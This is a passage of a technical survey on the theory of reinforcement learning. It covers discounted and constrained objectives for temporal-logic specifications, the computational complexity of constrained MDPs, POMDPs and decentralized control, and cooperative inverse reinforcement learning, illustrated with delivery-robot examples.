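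Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) show in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that a known p_min also helps certify a finished policy from samples. Their certificate gives each state a non-negative number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the policy reaches its goal. The expected remaining time is one such number. At a door that opens on average once in 100 tries, it is 100 before a try and averages 99 after it. Without p_min, no sample size calculated only from δ and the numbers of states and actions is enough to learn such a certificate or check a proposed one. With p_min, an algorithm can learn a model of the environment and compute the expected times in it, with a guarantee that these times will, with high probability, form a valid certificate for the real environment.

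### Changing the specification

A designer can instead replace the formula with a learnable one. The simplest replacement sets a deadline, such as "at the shelves within 1,000 steps". An exit with a one-in-a-million chance at each step will occur within that time in only about 0.1% of runs, so a learner that never discovers it loses almost nothing.

Ending all runs at a fixed time makes slow but reliable policies count as failures, so the robot may again prefer an unreliable shortcut to a corridor with a slow door. It also removes distinctions between formulas. For example, "infinitely often at the charger" and "eventually always at the charger" both come to mean "at the charger at the end".

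Discounted LTL replaces the hard deadline with a gradual loss of value. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) defines a score between 0 and 1 for each run, using a discount factor λ below 1 for each temporal operator. "Eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, and "always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. "Not" subtracts a score from 1, and "and" takes the lower of two scores.

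They prove that a PAC algorithm exists for every discounted formula. The algorithm only has to consider the first log ε / log λ steps, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula, because later events can change the score by at most ε. For λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps. However, the construction in the proof includes the history of labels in the state, and even a single yes-or-no label has 2^459 histories of this length, so the existence of a PAC algorithm does not mean that learning is practical.

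Discounting can also reverse the intended order of two runs. Suppose the robot should eventually reach the charger and never step on the stairs, with λ = 0.99. A run that reaches the charger at step 200 and never touches the stairs scores 0.99^200, or about 0.13. A run that reaches the charger at step 10 but steps on the stairs at step 100 scores the lower of 0.90 and 0.63, so it ranks higher despite breaking the rule. Even a contradictory formula can score well. For "always in the hall and eventually out of it", leaving after 69 steps scores about 0.5.

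If a formula uses several discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In one example, the longer the robot happens to wait in its first state, the longer it should stay in the second, so it has to count the waiting time. Computing an optimal policy for such formulas in a known environment was an open problem in 2023. If all the discount factors are equal, a finite reward machine with discounted reward reproduces the score exactly. This does not contradict the result that ordinary LTL cannot be translated into discounted reward, because the discounted formula has a different meaning.

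Deadlines and discounting both work because distant events have little effect on the score. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, turn this into a general test. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every such objective is PAC-learnable if the learner can look up scores without having to compute them. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, computing time is also bounded. An ordinary LTL formula gives every run a score of 0 or 1, so it is uniformly continuous only if, for some H, the first H steps of any run determine its score, which is the definition of a finitary formula.

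The test covers discounted reward machines, Bozkurt and colleagues' method with two discount factors, and geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires after a random time. The test is sufficient but not necessary, and its bounds need not be polynomial. Passing it also does not guarantee that the learned policy is good for the original formula. For Bozkurt and colleagues' method, that still depends on choosing large enough discount factors.

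### Learning in the limit

A learner can keep the original formula and assume nothing about the probabilities if it gives up any bound on the number of samples it needs. Alur and colleagues asked in 2021 whether any algorithm converges in the limit for all LTL specifications. Le and colleagues proved that one does, using their translation to limit-average reward.

Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it runs a PAC algorithm with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k². The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every successful round returns a policy with exactly the best limit-average reward. That round depends on the unknown probabilities, and the algorithm's output never indicates that it has been reached.

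Palasamudram and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for reachability by guessing p_min. At stage k, their algorithm sets its guess, its tolerance and its failure probability all to 1/2ᵏ. Suppose p_min, the probability of the rarest transition, is one in a million, and every non-optimal deterministic positional policy has a probability of reaching the goal at least 0.0001 below the best policy's. From stage 20 on, the guess is below p_min and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between policies, so any deterministic positional policy within the tolerance must be optimal. The probability that any of these stages returns a non-optimal policy is at most 2^(−20) + 2^(−21) + … = 2^(−19), or about one in 524,000.

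An engineer watching stage 20 does not know that the guarantee starts there, because a transition with a probability of one in a billion might not have appeared yet. In that case, the guarantee would start only at stage 30. Optimal policies appeared quickly in tests on standard benchmarks, but these results provide no stopping rule for a new environment.

### Regret

Regret is the total amount by which a learner falls short of the best possible performance during learning. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) gives an algorithm for formulas of the form "reach the goal while avoiding danger" and extends it to all of LTL. The extension requires a known p_min to work out which transitions are possible.

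Palasamudram and colleagues point out that a learner can have low regret and still produce infinitely many bad policies. A learner that fails on attempts 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making mistakes, but it has failed only 1,000 times after a million attempts, and its average regret tends to 0.

For reward machines, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) proves a lower bound on regret that holds even if the learner knows the machine, provided the agent can get from any combination of environment state and machine state to any other. In the worst case, regret over T steps grows at least in proportion to √(D · O · A · T), where O is the number of environment states and A is the number of actions. D is the diameter, the longest expected travel time between two combinations when the agent takes the fastest route. The number of machine states affects this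 bound only through D, which rare transitions can also increase. If the only route between two rooms is a door that opens once in a million tries, D is at least a million, and the lower bound is about a thousand times higher than for a diameter of 1.

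## Maximising reward under constraints

A run either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, but other requirements concern amounts. For example, a delivery robot should move as many parcels as it can on a limited battery charge. A constrained MDP models this by adding a cost for each state-action pair and a budget B. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the budget. A constrained MDP can also have several costs, each with its own budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

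Even in a known environment with explicitly listed states, the difficulty depends on what "within the budget" means and on whether the policy may randomise or use memory.

### A linear program for expected budgets

The mildest constraint limits only the expected cost. A policy's expected discounted cost is the dot product of the costs and its occupancy measure ρ, just as its value is the dot product of the rewards and ρ. The budget therefore adds one linear inequality to the linear program for the best policy:

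maximise Σ r(s, a) · ρ(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = μ(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′) for every state s,

Σ c(s, a) · ρ(s, a) ≤ B,

ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

Here μ(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ leads from s′ to s. Each further budget adds one inequality, and the program still takes polynomial time to solve. If it has no solution, no policy meets the budget.

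The program also covers policies with memory. For any policy with occupancy measure ρ, there is a memoryless policy that chooses action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ(s, a′) over all actions a′. The occupancy measures of both policies satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution for given action probabilities, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same reward and cost.

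Suppose the robot makes a single choice. Action A earns 10 and uses 4 units of charge, action B earns 2 and uses none, and the budget is 2 units on average. If the robot picks A with probability x, on average it earns 2 + 8x and uses 4x units, so x can be at most 1/2. At x = 1/2, it earns 6 on average. The only deterministic policy within the budget is to pick B, which earns 2.

Subtracting a penalty λ for each unit of charge turns this into an ordinary MDP, but no value of λ makes the equal mixture the only optimal policy. A is the better action when λ is below 2, and B is better when λ is above 2. At λ = 2, both actions have value 2, and so does every mixture of them, including those that exceed the budget. This is therefore another goal that no single reward can express.

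Many learning methods adjust the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the constraint penalty) during training, raising it while the policy violates the constraint and lowering it otherwise. In the example, the policy can alternate between always choosing A while the multiplier is below 2 and always choosing B while it is above 2. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that the multiplier has to adapt much faster than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy settled down under this timing but kept swinging between its extremes under the reverse timing. The post describes the reverse timing as the usual choice in papers that update the two at different speeds.

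An optimal policy seldom has to randomise much. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one constraint and ten states, such a policy uses at most eleven state-action pairs, so it randomises in at most one state.

The best policy also depends on where runs start, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy is optimal from every starting state. If half of all runs start in a state from which the robot uses no charge, always choosing A uses only 0.5 × 4 = 2 units of charge on average, which stays within the budget.

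### Why deterministic policies are harder to find

The equal mixture of A and B uses 4 units in half of its runs. This is harmless if the budget is shared across thousands of deliveries. But if the battery holds only 2 units, the robot runs out of power half the time, and staying within budget on average doesn't help someone who depends on a single run.

Randomising can be unacceptable even when the budget applies only to an average. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that recording the random numbers would make such behaviour reproducible, but the behaviour would still be hard to explain, and it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for it.

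Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem NP-hard, as Feinberg (2000) proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*. The input is an explicitly listed environment with rewards, costs and budgets, and the output is the best deterministic positional policy that meets the budgets in expectation. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether some round trip through a network visits every point exactly once.

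Suppose the points are N rooms and the robot's actions are the doors out of each room. The robot earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting room, and the discount factor γ is 1/2. Under a deterministic positional policy, the robot always leaves a given room by the same door, so it either returns to the start every m steps, for some m up to N, or never returns. The policy's value is 1/(1 − γᵐ) if the robot returns and 1 if it does not.

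With four rooms, round trips of one, two, three and four steps have values of 2, 4/3, 8/7 and 16/15, and never returning has a value of 1. Only a round trip through all four rooms has a value of 16/15. Deciding whether any deterministic positional policy meets both the constraints "at least 16/15" and "at most 16/15" is therefore NP-hard. With only the constraint "at least 16/15", finding the policy with the lowest value is still NP-hard.

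If the policy may randomise, the linear program solves the same problems in polynomial time. But the result does not establish whether a round trip exists, because a randomised policy can also average 16/15 by sometimes returning early and sometimes not returning at all. The larger set of policies is easier to search because its occupancy measures form a polytope, while the deterministic positional policies are only the corners. Verifying a given policy of either kind remains easy.

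### Budgets that hold in every run

A deterministic policy can still exceed its budget in some runs if the environment is random. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) compares several kinds of constraint for runs of H steps, in which costs add up without discounting.

| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expectation | The average total cost is at most B |
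| Chance | The total cost exceeds B with probability at most δ |
| Almost-sure | The total cost is at most B with probability 1 |
| Anytime | With probability 1, the running total is at most B after every step |

Almost-sure and anytime constraints differ only if some costs are negative. For example, if a car with a 50-litre tank burns 60 litres and then takes on 20, its final total of 40 is within the 50-litre limit, but it would have run out of fuel before refilling. McMahan and Zhu (2024) introduce anytime constraints for such cases in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, since a car "cannot run on expected or future gas". Keeping out of forbidden states, as a shield does, is the easy special case where entering a forbidden state costs 1 and the budget is 0.

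In general, maximising reward under an anytime constraint is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this by reducing the knapsack problem to it, which means choosing the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. The environment has one state and two actions, "take" and "skip", and each step offers one item. Suppose the robot has a budget of 10 units of charge and is offered three parcels in turn, worth 10, 7 and 6, which use 6, 5 and 5 units.

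The best policy skips the first parcel and takes the other two, earning a reward of 13 and using exactly 10 units of charge. The first parcel is worth the most, both in total and per unit of charge, but taking it leaves only 4 units, too few for either of the others, so the robot earns 10. If the budget had to hold only on average, the robot could always take the first parcel and take the second with probability 0.8. It would then earn 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 15.6 on average and use an average of 10 units, but 80 per cent of the runs would use 11.

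With n items, a policy that earns at least V within the budget exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution worth at least V. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-complete, even if all rewards and costs are deterministic, non-negative whole numbers. The rewards and costs in this reduction change from step to step. The problem is also hard if they stay the same, provided there are more states than steps, because the state can then record the current step.

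Randomising the policy does not help here. If a randomised policy is certain to stay within the budget, every choice it might make stays within the budget, so always making the best of those choices is at least as good.

Memory helps a robot earn more within a budget. Suppose the first step costs 10 or 0 with equal probability, the second offers a reward of 20 at a cost of 10, and the budget is 10. A robot that tracks its spending accepts the offer when the first step was free and earns 10 on average, while one that doesn't must always refuse and earns nothing.

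McMahan and Zhu's exact algorithm includes the total cost so far in the state and solves the resulting MDP. It takes time polynomial in the size of the environment and the number of different totals that can occur. The parcel example has at most 11 totals within the budget, and a battery meter with 100 levels would also be manageable. But if the costs have many digits, n parcels can produce up to 2ⁿ different totals. With random fractional costs, the algorithm took about a minute for 15 steps. For a fixed number of budgets, it takes polynomial time if the number of digits in the costs grows at most logarithmically with the size of the problem.

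With two or more budgets, it is NP-hard to find any policy that stays within all of them, whatever its reward. Suppose the robot has two batteries and must do a list of jobs, choosing which battery to use for each. Each battery holds exactly half of the total charge the jobs require. A policy stays within both budgets only if it splits the jobs into two groups that need equal charge. Deciding whether such a split exists is the NP-complete problem Partition. Jobs of 6, 5, 5 and 4 units can be split this way (6 + 4 and 5 + 5), but jobs of 6, 5 and 5 units cannot. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a small fraction of the best reward while staying strictly within two budgets. If the budgets only have to hold on average, the robot can choose the battery for each job by flipping a coin.

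### Giving up a little reward or a little budget

With a single constraint, the problem becomes tractable if we accept slightly less than the best reward. McMahan's 2024 algorithm handles one expectation, almost-sure or anytime constraint. It finds a deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint exactly and earns at most ε less than the best such policy. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the environment, the number of steps and 1/ε, provided that the largest reward is at most polynomial in the input size. Non-negative rewards can be much larger, and the algorithm then guarantees at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best reward.

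The algorithm finds the lowest cost of earning at least a given reward, then picks the highest reward whose cost is within the budget. In the parcel example, earning at least 13 costs 10 units and earning at least 14 costs 11, so the best reward within the budget is 13. When there are too many possible rewards to consider, the algorithm rounds them. This may lose a little reward, but it cannot exceed the budget, because the costs remain exact.

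In a random environment, the policy must set a reward target for each possible next state. The immediate reward plus the average of these targets must be at least the current target. Choosing targets that meet this condition and minimise the constrained quantity is itself a knapsack problem. The algorithm solves it approximately by processing the possible next states one at a time and rounding again.

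This is consistent with Feinberg's hardness result because the algorithm's policies use memory to track the current target and are only approximately optimal. With 30 rooms, a full round trip and never returning differ in value by about one part in a billion, far less than any practical ε.

With two budgets or a chance constraint, even finding a policy that strictly meets the constraints is NP-hard. McMahan's 2025 algorithm therefore finds a policy that may exceed each budget by up to ε but earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budgets. If a chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding a budget B to δ, the policy may exceed B + ε with probability up to δ + ε. The algorithm can combine different kinds of constraint, and it runs in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the costs are at most polynomial in the size of the input.

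The bound on the running time grows exponentially with the number of constraints. For m constraints, it contains the factor H^(6m+1) · S^(4m+2), where H is the number of steps and S is the number of states. With ten steps and ten states, this factor is 10^13 for one constraint and 10^33 for three. McMahan also proves that if the number of constraints grows as some power of the input size, it is NP-hard to find a policy that comes within ε of meeting them all, for any ε > 0. Only the combination of stochastic policies and expected budgets avoids this difficulty, because each budget then adds one inequality to the linear program.

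A designer who cannot tolerate any overspending can run this kind of algorithm with a budget of B − ε. The policy then stays within B, but its reward may be much lower than the best possible. With a budget of 9.9 instead of 10, the robot can no longer take the two smaller parcels, and the best reward drops from 13 to 10. McMahan and Zhu compared the two approaches under anytime constraints, on random problems with 10 to 50 steps and a tolerance of 10 per cent of the budget. The rewards were close even in the worst of ten trials, so such drops may be uncommon. Their approximate method also solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds.

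### Limits on what is still to come

Expected budgets let low-cost runs offset high-cost ones, while almost-sure budgets forbid any action with even a tiny chance of a large cost. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies a requirement between these two. After every history that can occur, the expected discounted cost of the rest of the run must be at most θ(s), a limit that depends on the current state s.

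One of their examples is a robot that enters a narrow passage near people. From then on, its expected risk of collision should be low, even if the average run is very safe. The requirement covers only future costs, so it does not replace a battery budget. A robot that has used most of its charge faces the same limit as one that has just started, unless the state records the charge.

Positional policies, which have no memory, can perform badly under these constraints. Suppose the robot starts in a paint store or a yard with equal probability and then enters a corridor, where it can take a shortcut with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit is 0 in the paint store and 1 elsewhere. A positional policy behaves the same way in the corridor wherever the robot started, so it can never take the shortcut and earns 0. A policy with memory can take the shortcut if the robot started in the yard and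 skip it otherwise, which earns γ/2, or 0.4 for γ = 0.8.

Gan and Mandal prove that finding an approximately optimal positional policy is NP-hard, even if the policy may randomise and slightly exceed each limit. The input is an explicitly listed environment with rewards, costs and limits. The result holds for every fixed γ between 0 and 1. The reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into an environment in which every reward is also a cost.

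1. The run starts by moving to a random clause of the formula.
2. The policy picks one of the clause's three entries, such as "x" or "not x", or ends the run with nothing.
3. Moving on from the entry to its variable earns γ if the entry is "x" and 0 if it is "not x".
4. At the variable, the policy chooses "true", which earns 0, or "false", which earns 1. The run then ends.

From an entry "x", the expected cost of the rest of the run must be at most γ. The other limits are too high to matter. The table shows the discounted reward from the entry onwards, and hence the cost.

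| Entry | Policy chooses "true" | Policy chooses "false" |
|---|---|---|
| x | γ | 2γ, which breaks the limit |
| not x | 0 | γ |

A policy therefore earns a clause's full reward only if it picks an entry that its own choices make true. A positional policy makes the same choice at a variable whichever clause the run came from, so its choices form one consistent assignment. If the formula is satisfiable, some policy earns γ³ in total, or 0.512 for γ = 0.8.

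The proof also rules out approximations, using Håstad's result that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than, say, 90 per cent of the clauses. For a formula of the second kind, a positional policy that exceeds each limit by at most 0.04 earns at most 0.95 × 0.512, or about 0.486. An algorithm that always came within 0.01 of the best reward could therefore distinguish the two kinds.

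The reduction fails for policies with memory. Such a policy can choose "true" after the entry "x" and "false" after the entry "not x", which earns 0.512 on every formula, satisfiable or not. Gan and Mandal prove that the problem is tractable in general when policies can have memory. For fixed γ, their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the input size, 1/ε and 1/δ, and finds a policy whose reward is at most ε below the best possible and which exceeds each limit by at most δ.

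The algorithm computes which pairs of expected reward and cost are achievable from each state. It starts with a square containing every conceivable pair and repeatedly removes those that exceed the state's limit or that no choice of actions can produce from the pairs remaining at the next states. Rounding to a grid ensures this process stops. The robot stores only a target pair, because a full table of the policy would need an entry for every history and could be exponentially large. At each step, it solves a linear program to obtain its action probabilities and a new target for each possible next state.

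Gan and Mandal's demonstration, with four states and five actions, finished after 37 rounds. But with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, γ = 0.8 and ε = δ = 0.1, the grid has about a million points per state, and each additional kind of cost multiplies that number by about a thousand.

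## Environments whose state is partly hidden

A policy for an MDP needs to observe the current state, but a robot may have only a noisy sensor, and no sensor measures what a person wants. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a finite set of observations to an MDP, with a probability for each observation in each state. The policy must choose actions based on the history of actions and observations.

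A belief assigns each state its probability given that history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns a belief b into

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(s′, o | s, a) / Pr(o | b, a),

where the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a robot needs a storeroom door to be unlocked. At each step, someone locks an unlocked door with probability 0.1, and a locked door stays locked. The robot's sensor is right 80 per cent of the time. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the door is unlocked. One step later, before any reading, this falls to 0.45. If the sensor then reads "unlocked", the unlocked state has weight 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 and the locked state has weight 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11, so the belief rises to 0.36/0.47, or about 0.77. If the reading one step later is "locked", the belief drops to about 0.36.

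The belief contains everything in the history that matters for later choices, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. However, there are infinitely many beliefs. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) describes two "curses" that make the obvious ways of planning impractical. The first is that the number of histories grows exponentially with time. With two actions and two observations, there are more than 10^18 histories after 30 steps. The second is that if a fine grid replaces the beliefs, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of states.

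### Checking a policy and finding a good one

A policy with finite memory is easy to evaluate if the model lists every state of the environment. The policy's memory and the environment's state together form a Markov chain. If the environment has 1,000 states and the memory has 8, an inspector can find the policy's expected discounted reward by solving 8,000 linear equations. This calculation averages over the hidden state, which the policy cannot see.

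Finding a good policy is much harder, even among stationary policies, which choose an action from the latest observation alone. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a reduction from 3-SAT:

1. The environment has one state for each entry in each clause, but the policy observes only the name of the entry's variable.
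2. The policy sets the variable to true or false. If this makes the entry true, the run moves to the next clause. Otherwise, it moves to the next entry of the same clause.
3. The run earns 1 if it gets through every clause and 0 if all three entries of some clause fail.

A stationary policy sets a variable to the same value wherever it appears, so it earns 1 exactly when its choices satisfy the whole formula. Deciding whether any stationary policy earns more than 0 is therefore NP-complete. Every policy earns either 0 or 1, so an algorithm that guaranteed any fixed positive fraction of the best stationary policy's reward would find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such a fraction, or even a policy at least as good as the average one.

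### Planning for a limited time

This construction does not work for a policy that depends on the whole history, because the policy can use that history to identify the current clause and set the same variable differently each time it appears. A reduction that proves planning is hard for such policies has to hide the clause from them.

Suppose the environment picks a clause of a Boolean formula at random, and the policy then sets the variables one by one without observing anything. The run succeeds if the hidden clause is true. Only a satisfying assignment succeeds with probability 1, so planning without observations is NP-hard. Lusena and colleagues widen the gap in success probability between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas by chaining m² copies of this test for a formula with m clauses. If no assignment satisfies all ten clauses of a formula, the chance of passing all 100 tests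 is at most 0.9^100, or about 0.00003.

Observations make the problem harder still. If coin flips set every second variable and the policy observes the results, then to succeed with probability 1 it needs a good reply to every possible sequence of flips. Deciding whether such replies exist means deciding whether a formula of the form "for some x₁, whatever x₂ is, for some x₃ …" is true, which is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. In their version of the problem, the input lists all states, probabilities and rewards, the number of steps is at most polynomial in the input size, and the question is whether some policy's expected reward reaches a given number. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can work through the tree of histories one branch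 at a time.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an optimal policy most likely cannot be run efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance. Lusena and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate the best expected reward to within a constant factor unless P equals PSPACE.

### Planning without a time limit

If runs can last forever, a belief can store an unlimited amount of information. Take a machine with two hidden states, and let x be the probability that it is in the second. Action 0 changes x to x/2, and action 1 changes it to (1 + x)/2. Starting from x = 0, the actions 1, 1, 0 give 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, and the digits after the point are the actions in reverse order.

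With a few more states, a machine can keep two such records, and its chance of success can depend on whether they are equal. Such machines can encode Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable puzzle about laying dominoes in a row so that the top and bottom halves spell the same text. It is therefore undecidable whether some sequence of actions makes such a machine succeed with more than a given probability. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) shows that the problem remains undecidable even for one fixed machine with 11 states, where only the starting probabilities vary.

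A machine of this kind is a POMDP without observations. Madani, Hanks and Condon used this connection to prove that no algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a goal in a POMDP, even to within 1/3, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. For discounted reward, no algorithm can decide whether the best value reaches a given number, but an algorithm can approximate that value as closely as desired by considering only a finite number of steps.

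### Temporal-logic specifications

LTL has no discounting, so distant events cannot be treated as negligible. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) summarises known results for general POMDPs and proves new ones for revealing POMDPs, in which every visit to a state has some chance of producing an observation that identifies the state with certainty. The input is the product of the environment and the formula's automaton, so building the automaton requires additional computation.

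| Question | Reaching a goal, general | Any LTL formula, general | Any LTL formula, revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a policy succeed with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can policies get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| What is the best probability, approximately? | Undecidable | Undecidable | In EXPTIME |

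An algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches a goal with probability 1, because it can ignore the exact probabilities and track only the set of states the system might be in. With n states, there are at most 2ⁿ − 1 such sets.

The same method fails for other formulas, as Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revelations*. Suppose a lamp in a closed room has a 50 per cent chance of burning out at each step, and the robot cannot see it. The lamp will certainly burn out eventually, but the set of possible states is {on, off} at every step after the first. If the algorithm counts this set as "on", it wrongly approves "eventually always on" and wrongly rejects "eventually always off", which holds with probability 1. In a revealing POMDP, uncertainty cannot build up indefinitely in this way, and the sets of possible states contain enough information to decide whether a policy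 can succeed with probability 1.

Baier, Bertrand and Größer (2008) proved in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* that, even when the agent receives no observations, it is undecidable whether some sequence of actions gives "infinitely often p" a positive probability. Safety is an exception, since the best probability of staying safe forever can be approximated in every POMDP, as Fijalkow and colleagues note.

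Limit-average reward can express some LTL specifications, but no algorithm can approximate its best value for POMDPs in general. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* that approximating this value is EXPTIME-complete for revealing POMDPs. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is EXPTIME-hard for any fixed error below 1/2.

### Several agents with separate observations

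Two robots that share a goal but not their observations are harder to plan for than one. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000) that deciding whether a good pair of policies exists is NEXP-complete, even when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have proofs checkable in exponential time. It is known to be strictly larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem, regardless of any unproved assumption.

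The proof uses a tiling puzzle on a huge square grid. The environment picks two positions at random and tells each robot one of them, bit by bit. Each robot then names a tile. The robots lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, if their tiles for neighbouring positions do not match, or if the tile in the first corner is wrong. They can be sure never to lose a point only if both policies follow the same correct tiling of the entire grid. With 20 bits per coordinate, telling the robots both positions takes only 80 steps, but the tiling has about a trillion tiles.

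A single agent can plan from its belief, but these robots have no shared belief. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to this, and notes that making all observations public turns the problem back into an ordinary POMDP. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) also gives polynomial-time algorithms for some goal-directed tasks in which the agents' movements and observations are independent.

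### When the hidden quantity is what a person wants

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) represents the person's preference by a fixed parameter θ. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, so the robot can learn about θ from what the person does.

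In one example, the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51, a person working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that assumes the person chose this way infers that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, for a total reward of (2 + 90) × 0.51 = 46.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total reward of 51. The best plan therefore includes how the person should teach the robot.

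A single planner who does not know θ can plan for both the robot and the person, because θ never changes and is the only thing the robot does not know. Planning for two agents with different information is NEXP-hard in general, but that result does not apply here. At each step, the planner picks an action for the robot and a rule that gives the person an action for every possible θ. This turns the game into a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| states, where S is the set of world states and Θ is the set of possible preferences. To act optimally, the robot needs only the world state and its belief about θ, and the person needs only these and θ itself.

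*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of preferences. With three actions for the person, five for the robot and ten possible preferences, the planner has 3^10 × 5 = 295,245 choices at each step.

The reduction proves only that CIRL is no harder than planning in this larger POMDP. But a simple case shows that CIRL is NP-hard. Suppose the person can send one of k signals, after which the robot does one of several jobs, each of which satisfies some of the possible preferences. The pair can succeed whatever the person prefers if and only if some k jobs together satisfy all the possible preferences. Deciding whether such jobs exist is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete.

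The difficulty comes from communicating the preference, not from ignorance alone. If the person sends no signals and θ affects only the reward, the robot can average the possible rewards and solve an ordinary MDP. If the designer assumes a fixed rule for how the person acts, the person becomes part of the environment, and the robot faces a POMDP in which θ is hidden but never changes. The resulting plan cannot improve how the person teaches, and its guarantees depend on the assumed rule being right.

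### Restrictions that make planning easier

A fixed hidden preference is easier to handle than a general hidden state. Fijalkow and colleagues study POMDPs in which an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and observation. These include any environment where the world state is visible and the hidden part never changes. They prove that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal to any desired accuracy, which is impossible for POMDPs in general. Information about the hidden part is never lost, so an agent that stays in one part of the environment either learns to tell the possible states apart or has only finitely many beliefs to consider. The algorithm is guaranteed to halt but may be slow. The theorem does not cover a person whose preferences drift at random without any visible sign.

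*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) compares several restrictions for exact planning over a limited number of steps.

| What the agent observes | Complexity |
|---|---|
| The state at every step | In P |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| At each step, either the state or nothing | NP-complete |
| Sometimes the state, otherwise a partial clue | PSPACE-complete |
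| Any clues, but nothing in the environment is random after the start | NP-complete |

In the third case, an optimal plan needs only one action for each combination of the last state seen, when it was seen and the current time, so it is short enough to check quickly. If the agent also gets partial clues about the state, the number of possible histories is exponential again. Planning is then PSPACE-hard even if the agent sees the true state half the time on average, because it may never see the state during a run, and an optimal plan has to cover that case too.

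A designer may also have several candidate environments without probabilities for them, and want the best worst-case reward. This problem is PSPACE-complete even if the world state is always visible.

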